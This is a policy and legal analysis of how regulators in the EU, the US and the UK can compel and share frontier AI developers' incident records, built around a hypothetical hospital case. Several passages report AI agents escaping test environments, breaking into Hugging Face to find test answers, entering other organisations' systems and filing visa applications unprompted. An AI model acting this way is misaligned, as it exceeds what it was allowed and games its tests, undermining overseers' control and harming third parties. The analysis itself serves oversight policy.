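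A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission then learns of the suspected breach but loses its local contact. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the models pose systemic risks. The representative's file would show how the provider had designed and tested the model, but it probably wouldn't include the raw logs of an incident in a hospital.

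### The first requests for information

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm acts as an authorised representative for providers, dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had published the news three days before that, so the earlier date is more likely.

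The Commission did not name the recipients. In August, Virkkunen said they included developers of some of the most advanced models but not every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. In November, she described them as all the main AI companies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic were presumably among them.

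On safety, the Commission asked how developers:

- protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
- give outside evaluators access to their models
- respond to safety recommendations from outside
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules after failing to publish a summary of their training data or to answer informal questions. But Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, were about safety and security. Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, so a single round of letters may have covered both subjects.

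The letters' legal force is less clear. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the Act distinguishes a simple request, which a company may leave unanswered, from a formal decision, which it must answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and obliges the provider to answer, so on its wording the companies had to answer the first letter. Mondaq also calls the requests legally binding, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that had not replied.

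It did not need to, because every company had replied by November, according to Diário de Notícias, and the AI Office was analysing the answers. The replies gave the Commission information that it could in principle share, though sharing some of it, such as the details of a developer's security, would be risky.

### Incidents that began in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the solution to the test, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

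Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. Hardwareluxx, relaying that report, says the Commission had found their voluntary accounts insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong, since in November Virkkunen still spoke of an investigation as something the Commission could open later.

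On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

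Any power to compel is limited because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and a regulator will rarely think to ask about it. If the hospital's regulator relied on the Commission's files, its information would have the same gaps. It might also be able to fill a gap in those files, because it would know about an incident that the developer had missed.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two companies' incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx, experts generally thought the Act did not apply, but a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped from a test and affected the European market.

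Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But that duty applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and a company could argue that a model it has never released does not yet have a provider under the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot compel disclosure of some of the most useful information about frontier models, the records of what they did before release. The hospital case would not raise this problem, because the developer had already released the model.

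### How information moves inside the Union

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with European law. They supervise many AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce model providers' duties. A national authority may therefore investigate a product whose behaviour depends on a model the authority has no power to examine.

Under Article 75(3), a market surveillance authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it has made every appropriate effort and still cannot get the information it needs about the model underlying a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those for uses such as law enforcement and safety-related products. The AI Office must then enforce access and supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The securities regulators' MMoU has no such deadline. Article 88(2) is broader and lets a market surveillance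 authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers whenever this is necessary and proportionate to the authority's tasks under the Act.

Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also supervised most systems that a developer builds on its own model. When a high-risk system of this kind is involved in a serious incident, the AI Office must promptly forward relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. A national authority that suspects that one of these systems breaches the Act can ask the AI Office to assess it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A national authority can also carry out an inspection in its own territory on the AI Office's behalf.

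A regulator inside the Union can therefore benefit from all three legal capacities that sharing requires. The Commission can compel a provider to disclose information, do so to help a national authority, and pass on the result. Such help is easier to arrange within the Union than for a regulator outside it, because the authorities enforce the same Act and must follow the same confidentiality rules.

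### Sharing confidential information outside the Union

Article 78 obliges everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Its fifth paragraph contains the gateway for sharing such information with other countries. The Commission and member states may exchange it with foreign regulators on these conditions:

- The recipient is a regulatory authority.
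- A bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement is in place, and it guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.
- The exchange is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements.

An AI safety institute might not qualify as a recipient, because the recipient must be a regulatory authority. A government could perhaps route the information through a regulator, but the arrangement would have to allow the regulator to share it with the institute.

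Article 78 does not name any countries, so a foreign regulator would first have to establish whether a suitable arrangement covers it. The word "multilateral" suggests that one agreement among many AI regulators would be enough, without a separate one for each country. The word "arrangement" might also include a non-binding memorandum like the MMoU. Such a memorandum cannot guarantee much by itself, so the Commission would probably want to see that the foreign regulator's own law protected the information, for instance by exempting it from freedom-of-information requests, as American law does for some records the SEC receives from abroad.

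It is also unclear what "adequate" confidentiality would mean once the foreign regulator wanted to use the information. Under the MMoU, a requesting authority can use bank records in proceedings that may be public. If the regulator in the hospital's country fined the developer and the developer appealed, the logs might have to appear in open court. An arrangement that allowed this might not satisfy Article 78, but forbidding it would make the logs much less useful. The paragraph does not specify how the information may be used, so the arrangement would have to.

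The Act lets the Commission share a developer's information without the developer's consent, but the Commission may refuse to share it with a foreign regulator even when every condition is met. It would be tempted to refuse if, for example, the US government objected to an American developer's secrets being sent to a third country.

Article 78(2) also limits what data the Commission will have available to share. It allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This protects developers and reduces the damage if someone breaks into the Commission's computers. But if a foreign regulator learned of a problem two years after the Commission had closed its own inquiry, the Commission might already have deleted the logs.

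The rules differ again if the hospital was using a booking assistant that the developer had built on its own model. The AI Office would probably supervise that assistant as an AI system. It could order the company to preserve its records, which would help a slower foreign regulator. However, Article 75a(8) limits the use of information that the AI Office collects with these powers to "the purpose of this Regulation". A developer could argue that a foreign investigation under foreign law is a different purpose. The Commission could answer that Article 78(5) is part of the same Regulation and expressly allows sharing. The section on model providers has no equivalent restriction, so the legal basis for sharing information about models is stronger.

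Member states can conclude their own arrangements, so a national authority that had received information about a model from the AI Office could perhaps send it to a foreign regulator under one of these. Article 78(3) requires an authority to consult whoever supplied information before disclosing it, but only for certain systems used in policing, border control, immigration and asylum. The Commission might reasonably worry that its information would be shared more widely than it intended.

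*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Brussels was looking towards a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections. A general agreement on safety principles would not allow EU authorities to share confidential information with foreign regulators unless it also guaranteed confidentiality.

### Whether the Commission can compel information for someone else

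Suppose a suitable arrangement exists and the regulator in the hospital's country asks the Commission for the developer's logs. The Commission does not have them, so it would need to demand them from the developer.

Article 91 does not appear to let the Commission request the logs solely to help the foreign regulator. The logs would be additional information, which the Commission may request only where necessary to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. Article 92 does not help either, because it covers compliance with the Act and systemic risks in the Union. The Act lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers, and gives a panel of scientific advisers a similar right, but it contains no such provision for foreign regulators. By contrast, Congress expressly authorized the SEC to investigate at a foreign regulator's request.

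Article 91 can arguably be read more widely, because the condition about compliance comes after the words "additional information" and grammatically need not apply to the documentation that providers already have to draw up. On that reading, the Commission could request a developer's record of a serious incident for a purpose other than compliance. But Article 88 grants the Commission its powers in order to supervise and enforce the rules on models, and Article 78(2) confines it to data that is strictly necessary for exercising those powers. A developer fined for refusing could make both points to the Court of Justice and would have a good chance of winning. Even if it lost, the wider reading would probably not cover the raw logs.

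The gateway in Article 78(5) permits the exchange of confidential information, but it is hard to read it as a power to compel a company to produce more.

The Commission may often have its own reason to request the logs. Developers tend to sell the same model in many countries, and a model that deletes appointments in a foreign hospital could do the same in a European one. The foreign regulator's letter could prompt the Commission to check whether the developer had assessed the risk properly and reported the incident. As long as that inquiry was genuine, the Commission could legitimately use Article 91 to obtain the logs for it, and could then share them through the gateway.

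But the foreign regulator could not count on it. The developer may not offer the model in Europe, or the hospital may have set the model up badly. In the second case, the foreign regulator would want the logs as evidence against the hospital, but the Commission would have no reason to doubt the developer. The two regulators may also need different records. The Commission might be satisfied with the developer's summary of the fault, while the foreign regulator needed a minute-by-minute account of what the model did in one hospital.

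IOSCO asks applicants for the MMoU whether they can help a foreign regulator even where nobody could have broken a domestic law. On this reading of Article 91, the Commission would have to answer no. It has a strong power to compel information and conditional permission to share it, but no general power to assist regulators outside the Union.

The European Parliament and the Council could pass a short amendment allowing the Commission to use Article 91 at the request of a foreign regulator that has a confidentiality arrangement and has promised similar help in return. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers for its tasks, which would be an occasion to consider the amendment.

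## The United States: voluntary federal testing, state reporting laws and the FTC

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so a foreign regulator that wants a frontier developer's records will usually need help from the United States. No American agency regulates AI as such. In December 2026 states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

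The regulator in the hospital's country would therefore have to approach bodies with narrower jobs. The federal testing centre needs a developer's consent to examine a model that is not publicly available. Some states collect reports of serious incidents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can compel a company to hand over records, including for a foreign agency, but only on certain subjects.

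### Federal testing by consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. It can test publicly available models without the developer's consent, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but it needs consent to access unreleased ones. CAISI has no statutory basis, so an administration could close it without asking Congress.

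CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute and imposes no duties on companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story in Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The government hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians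 will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

More important for a foreign regulator, the centre has stopped publishing its reports. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Anyone can use a published report, but unpublished results may contain information that a developer supplied in confidence. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose such information without legal authority. The centre could presumably share the results if the developer agreed, but no statute specific to the centre authorises it to send them abroad without that agreement.

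Some of the centre's partners still publish, including Scale AI, which has released a test of 600 chemistry questions and its findings on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. A foreign regulator can read that finding but could not easily rerun the test, because Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

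In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it while drafting legislation. It is also hard for foreign regulators to request a test result without knowing which tests the government runs.

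On 16 October the centre and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during model training or testing. The practices cover cases in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three bodies ask developers to keep the model weights and test environments that investigators would need, and to report incidents and near-misses to the centre and the National Security Agency. A developer that follows the practices will have better records to hand over, but the practices do not require it to hand them over.

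### The White House accord and the demand for incident reports

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking other systems
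- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent outsider assess them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The reports therefore go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments gives a government the right to read them. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Still, if companies keep their promises, each will have an outsider's written assessment of whether its monitoring works, which a regulator with the power to compel disclosure could demand.

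The administration took a firmer tone in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and another in May. In response, the new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and fix them. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which adds that the reported statement did not specify penalties or how compliance would be monitored.

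The instruction may have little legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's reported charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. This suggests that officials do not think the law already requires it. The group has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. Companies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the government, but a foreign regulator would still need an American agency with permission to pass on the companies' reports.

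### The bill closest to a federal law

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

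The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a summary of a new version that would not override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

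Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Even if the bill becomes law, a duty to report incidents to the federal government will help foreign regulators only if it or another statute lets officials share the reports with them. Congress could easily leave out such a provision, because its debate has mostly been about the states.

### Reports to California, New York and Illinois

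California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

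The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deletion of several thousand hospital appointments would probably not qualify unless a patient was physically harmed. If it did not qualify, the developer might have no incident to report to California, which would then have no report to share with other regulators.

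SB 53 requires the larger developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A foreign regulator worried about what a developer is doing with an unreleased model would learn more from these summaries than from most incident reports.

The Act does not give the Office a general power to demand the logs behind a report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and has broader powers to subpoena records when investigating breaches of state law. Those powers would help if the attorney general suspected the developer of hiding an incident, but they might not help a foreign regulator investigating a breach of its own law, because SB 53 does not provide a power to assist foreign regulators.

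The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list omits foreign authorities, so a developer could argue that the legislature meant to exclude them, and a court might well agree. California could perhaps send a report to a federal agency that has its own power to share information abroad, but that agency's conditions would then apply.

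New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an AI oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have let officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with few redactions. Negotiations with the governor then changed much of the bill, so the June text does not reliably show what the new office can demand.

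The department is well placed to cooperate with foreign regulators, because it supervises international banks and insurers and already deals with their regulators abroad. Despite its experience of sharing bank information, it could share AI incident reports only through a gateway that covers them.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring safety audits, which Crowell & Moring single out in their account of the accord. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own procedures, whereas an incident report is the developer's account of one failure. How useful an audit is to a foreign regulator depends on whether Illinois officials receive the full findings or only a summary, and on whether state law lets them send either abroad.

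All these laws face some risk from the federal government. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. States with laws that the administration considered "onerous" could also lose some federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a court could strike down California's law or Congress could override it. A foreign regulator that relied on the reports California requires could then lose them.

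### Whether a state can make its own arrangement

Even if California gave its officials an assistance power and a gateway, it might be unclear whether they could sign an agreement with foreign regulators. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, or to enter into any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power without the consent of Congress.

Read literally, the second rule might cover a memorandum between California and a foreign AI regulator. In *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), a case about a fugitive whom Vermont's governor wanted to send to Canada, Chief Justice Taney read it almost that broadly, but the Supreme Court divided evenly. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the court read it more narrowly, saying that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that could increase their political power at the expense of federal supremacy. That dispute was between two states,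 so there is some doubt about whether the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments.

In 2019 the first Trump administration sued California over its agreement with Quebec to link their carbon permit markets. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020, finding that the agreement was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed the consent of Congress. A non-binding memorandum about answering letters from foreign officials looks less intrusive than a shared carbon market, but the ruling came only from a trial court.

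The president's foreign policy may be a greater obstacle. A 1999 California law required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe during the Nazi era, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's policy of settling such claims through negotiation. If the federal government were negotiating with other countries about access to American AI developers' secrets, it could likewise argue that a state such as California was weakening its position by sharing them separately.

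An international agreement can include regulators below the national level. In Canada, the provinces regulate securities and there is no national securities regulator to sign for them, so the regulators of Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have each signed IOSCO's MMoU. IOSCO needed signatories that could obtain the records, and in Canada those were the provincial commissions.

There is also an American precedent in insurance, where several state departments have joined a similar memorandum run by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Congress has long accepted that insurance is mainly a state matter, but it has not made the same choice about AI. It could remove much of the constitutional doubt by consenting in advance to state agreements on AI information, perhaps in the same bill that decides which state laws survive. Until then, California's main difficulty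 is more basic than the constitutional one, because a body that receives reports but cannot compel the underlying records for a foreign authority would fail a test like IOSCO's.

### The FTC's power to act for foreign agencies

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In an investigation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. It can send one to anyone it has reason to believe has relevant material, including companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. A recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, as the SEC can.

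Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also allows the agency to order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect a particular violation. On 28 October 2026 it gave nine companies 45 days to explain how they use personal data to set prices and workers' pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). The FTC could presumably use such orders to study how AI developers advertise the safety of their products.

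The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the FTC to use its investigative powers on behalf of foreign agencies. Congress passed it mainly to deal with spam, spyware and fraud across borders. The conditions for help are:

- The requesting authority must have legal power to investigate or enforce the law, and must make its request in writing.
- It must be investigating possible violations, or already bringing proceedings.
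- The foreign law must prohibit fraudulent or deceptive commercial practices, or practices substantially similar to those prohibited by the laws that the FTC administers. Competition law does not count.
- The requesting authority must not belong to a country that the United States has designated as a sponsor of terrorism.

Even if these conditions are met, the FTC may decline to help. Like the SEC, it must consider whether the other agency will help in return and whether helping would prejudice the American public interest. It must also consider whether the conduct is likely to injure a significant number of people. As with the SEC's power, the conduct need not break American law.

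The Act also contains an information gateway, which lets the FTC give a foreign agency confidential material from its files if the agency certifies that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement. The agency must show a genuine legal basis for keeping it confidential, and the investigation must generally concern the same kinds of practice. If a foreign agency requires confidentiality as a condition of providing information, the Act lets the FTC withhold that information from freedom-of-information requests.

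The Act also lets the FTC negotiate an international agreement, with the secretary of state's approval, if a foreign agency's own law requires one before it can cooperate. This could matter to the European Commission, which needs a confidentiality arrangement before it can share confidential information under the AI Act.

In the hospital case, the FTC's ability to help depends largely on how similar the foreign law is to the law the FTC enforces. Suppose the developer advertised that its model would never delete a record without asking, although its own tests had shown otherwise. If the regulator in the hospital's country enforces a law against misleading commercial claims, its request would easily qualify under the Act. The FTC could then demand the test results and the logs, even if the developer had made the claim only to foreign customers.

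An American counterpart is harder to find if the same regulator is instead enforcing a duty to assess systemic risks or report incidents. The regulator could argue that releasing a carelessly tested model is an unfair practice. In American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This definition might cover harm to patients who missed treatment, but probably not a developer's failure to file paperwork on time if nobody was harmed.

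The FTC could also open its own investigation. The SAFE WEB Act made clear that the ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers foreign commerce if important conduct took place in the United States, even when the victims are abroad. A developer that designed, tested and advertised its model in California would probably meet that condition. The FTC could then collect the logs for that investigation and share them through the gateway.

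These powers will expire on 30 September 2027 unless Congress extends the Act again, as it did in 2012 and 2020. Without an extension, the FTC could still investigate American developers for its own purposes, but it would lose the Act's authority to compel records for foreign agencies and share confidential files with them. If AI regulators admitted the FTC to an agreement in early 2027, the agency might cease to qualify within months.

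### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed it was investigating the AI industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. Reuters called the inquiry the first official American enforcement action over AI agents that had gone out of control.

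On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By early November the FTC had not taken formal action against either company.

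The FTC may therefore soon hold many incident records from American developers. A foreign consumer agency investigating the same incidents could ask for copies through the gateway, and the FTC would not have to send the developers another demand. But the FTC might prefer to decide whether to sue before sharing them. If it used its assistance power to collect more records, it would also have to consider the American public interest. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. He might weigh a foreign request for a leading developer's records differently from a request about a telephone scam.

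His view of the incidents could also affect what the FTC collects. He told Reuters in September that the logs showed AI systems following their instructions rather than acting on their own. If the FTC starts from this view, it may focus on what managers told the systems to do and what they told customers, and spend less time on why a model went beyond its task.

Many of the questions raised by frontier models have little to do with consumers. The immediate victim was another company when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a government department when Anthropic's model filled in visa forms. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon may be dangerous before any customer has used it, and so may a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The theft of model weights might not affect consumers at all. The FTC could investigate such cases if they involved an unfair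 practice or a misleading claim, but it has no general responsibility for public safety or national security.

Deception law can apply to many of these subjects because developers make many public promises. If a company publishes the safety framework that California requires and then ignores it, the FTC could argue that the company misled its customers. The same argument might apply to the White House accord, whose signatories say they are committed to controls and audits. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about a chatbot's safety than for one about a board committee. Using deception law this way would also give developers a reason to promise less wherever the law leaves them a choice.

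Anthropic's application to list its shares could also bring in the SEC, because securities law covers false statements to investors about safety, but only what investors were told. A foreign AI regulator that wants the results of dangerous-capability tests every few months, when nobody has been deceived or injured, cannot rely on the FTC or the SEC to obtain them by compulsion on its behalf. Unless a US state gains the power to provide the results, the regulator will have to ask the developer or a testing body that works with the developer's consent.

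## Safety institutes that depend on developers' consent

Britain's AI Security Institute, like its American counterpart, needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of a government department, not a regulator, and Parliament has given it no power to compel cooperation.

### Access by agreement

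The arrangement dates from a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to work together on testing new models before and after release. The understanding was not binding and left the practical details for later.

A year later, the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The institutes published findings on the models' capabilities, including biological and cyber capabilities, and cautioned that their testing had been done with limited time and resources. In July 2025 the British government and OpenAI signed a voluntary, legally non-binding memorandum that promised the British institute more technical information.

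These documents do not specify whether the institute must later delete the internal test results a developer gives it or keep them from other governments, or whether the developer has a say in what the institute publishes. These are the terms a foreign regulator would most want to know.

In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) gives a transcript of his exchange with Burnham, the prime minister, at a committee hearing on 30 November. Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator, and Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redactions, such as security. But a regulator with only the published version could not judge that reason, because it would not know what Anthropic had removed.

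### When a developer refuses

The institute can test a model after its release even if the developer refuses to cooperate. It can pay for access like any other customer, or download the weights if the developer has published them. A paying customer normally gets the model with its safeguards switched on, which makes it harder to find out what the model could do without them. The developer's terms of use may also forbid the attacks that testers need to try. If the developer uses a model only for its own work, outsiders cannot test it.

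The institute can also take its concerns to ministers. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. He read parts of the letter to the committee the next day. A warning like this may change government policy, but it would not help the hospital's regulator get the developer's logs.

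Other British regulators have compulsory powers. Ofcom could demand records from an AI company whose service falls under the Online Safety Act, but only for its own work under that Act. It could not do so just to help the institute finish a test.

Ministers said in 2024 that they would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Two years later, Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate. At the November hearing he proposed four principles:

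- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep it away from bad actors.

The second and third principles would need compulsory powers to work against an unwilling developer. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency. None of these measures would let the institute compel a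 developer to do anything.

Parliament may yet go further. Liam Byrne said the principles echoed a report on AI safety that he and his colleagues had published two weeks earlier. Burnham said some people in the laboratories had told him that governments needed to intervene, so a bill might meet less resistance from the industry than it once would have.

### What consent gains and loses

One advantage of voluntary access is speed. A developer can let testers in as soon as the two sides agree, even if no legislature has considered the risk being tested. Compulsion can take much longer. Ofcom's dispute with Meta, TikTok and X over its information notices lasted about eight months, during which a frontier developer might have released several models.

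However, an agreement works quickly only if the developer wants it to. A company in a hurry to release a model can give testers only a few days, and the institute must then accept a rushed test or do no test at all.

People may also speak more freely when they are not answering a legal demand. An engineer might mention a strange result that nobody at the company understands yet. If the remark could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to review it first. This is plausible but hard to check, since outsiders rarely learn what a company has withheld.

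Recent evidence on developers' candour is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public, but their accounts were incomplete. Developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse to cooperate, so an institute that relies on consent could struggle to get information from the companies that worry it most.

Testers also need technical help from developers, which may include a version of the model without its safeguards or advice on how to get the best performance out of it. A statute can require developers to give access more easily than it can require them to be helpful. But the Commission's powers under the AI Act suggest that regulators can test models in considerable depth without developers' consent.

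A government can combine voluntary cooperation with compulsory powers. When the EU's AI Office talks informally to a developer, the developer knows that a formal request may follow. Britain could do something similar by giving compulsory powers to a regulator and leaving the institute to test models by agreement.

The difficulty would be deciding what the institute could tell the regulator. If testers passed on everything they saw, developers would be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator, but if testers passed on nothing, the regulator would lack the best technical information in the government. One compromise would be to pass on only evidence of serious danger, but developers would want to know in advance what counted as serious.

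### How sharing can endanger access

Sharing information with institutes abroad may also make developers less willing to provide it. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that an institute that shares a company's secrets too widely may lose the company's trust. If the law does not compel the company to provide information, the company can then withhold it. This would be especially harmful if the institute did not know what to ask for, because it would not notice what was missing.

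Thurnherr writes about the British and American institutes, which know more than most of their foreign partners because they have frontier developers in their own countries. She sees good reasons for them to share what they know. If institutes agreed on how to test models, developers would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Smaller institutes could also avoid repeating work, although she warns that some repetition helps catch mistakes.

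Her framework applies two tests to any information that would be useful to share. An institute should ask whether the information may be proprietary or otherwise sensitive. It should also ask whether a leak could help somebody to build more capable models or could increase risks to national security. If the answer to both is no, it should share the information by default. If the answer to either is a clear yes, it should not share it with the whole network for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. Everything else needs a decision case by case. The results fall into three tiers:

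| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network |
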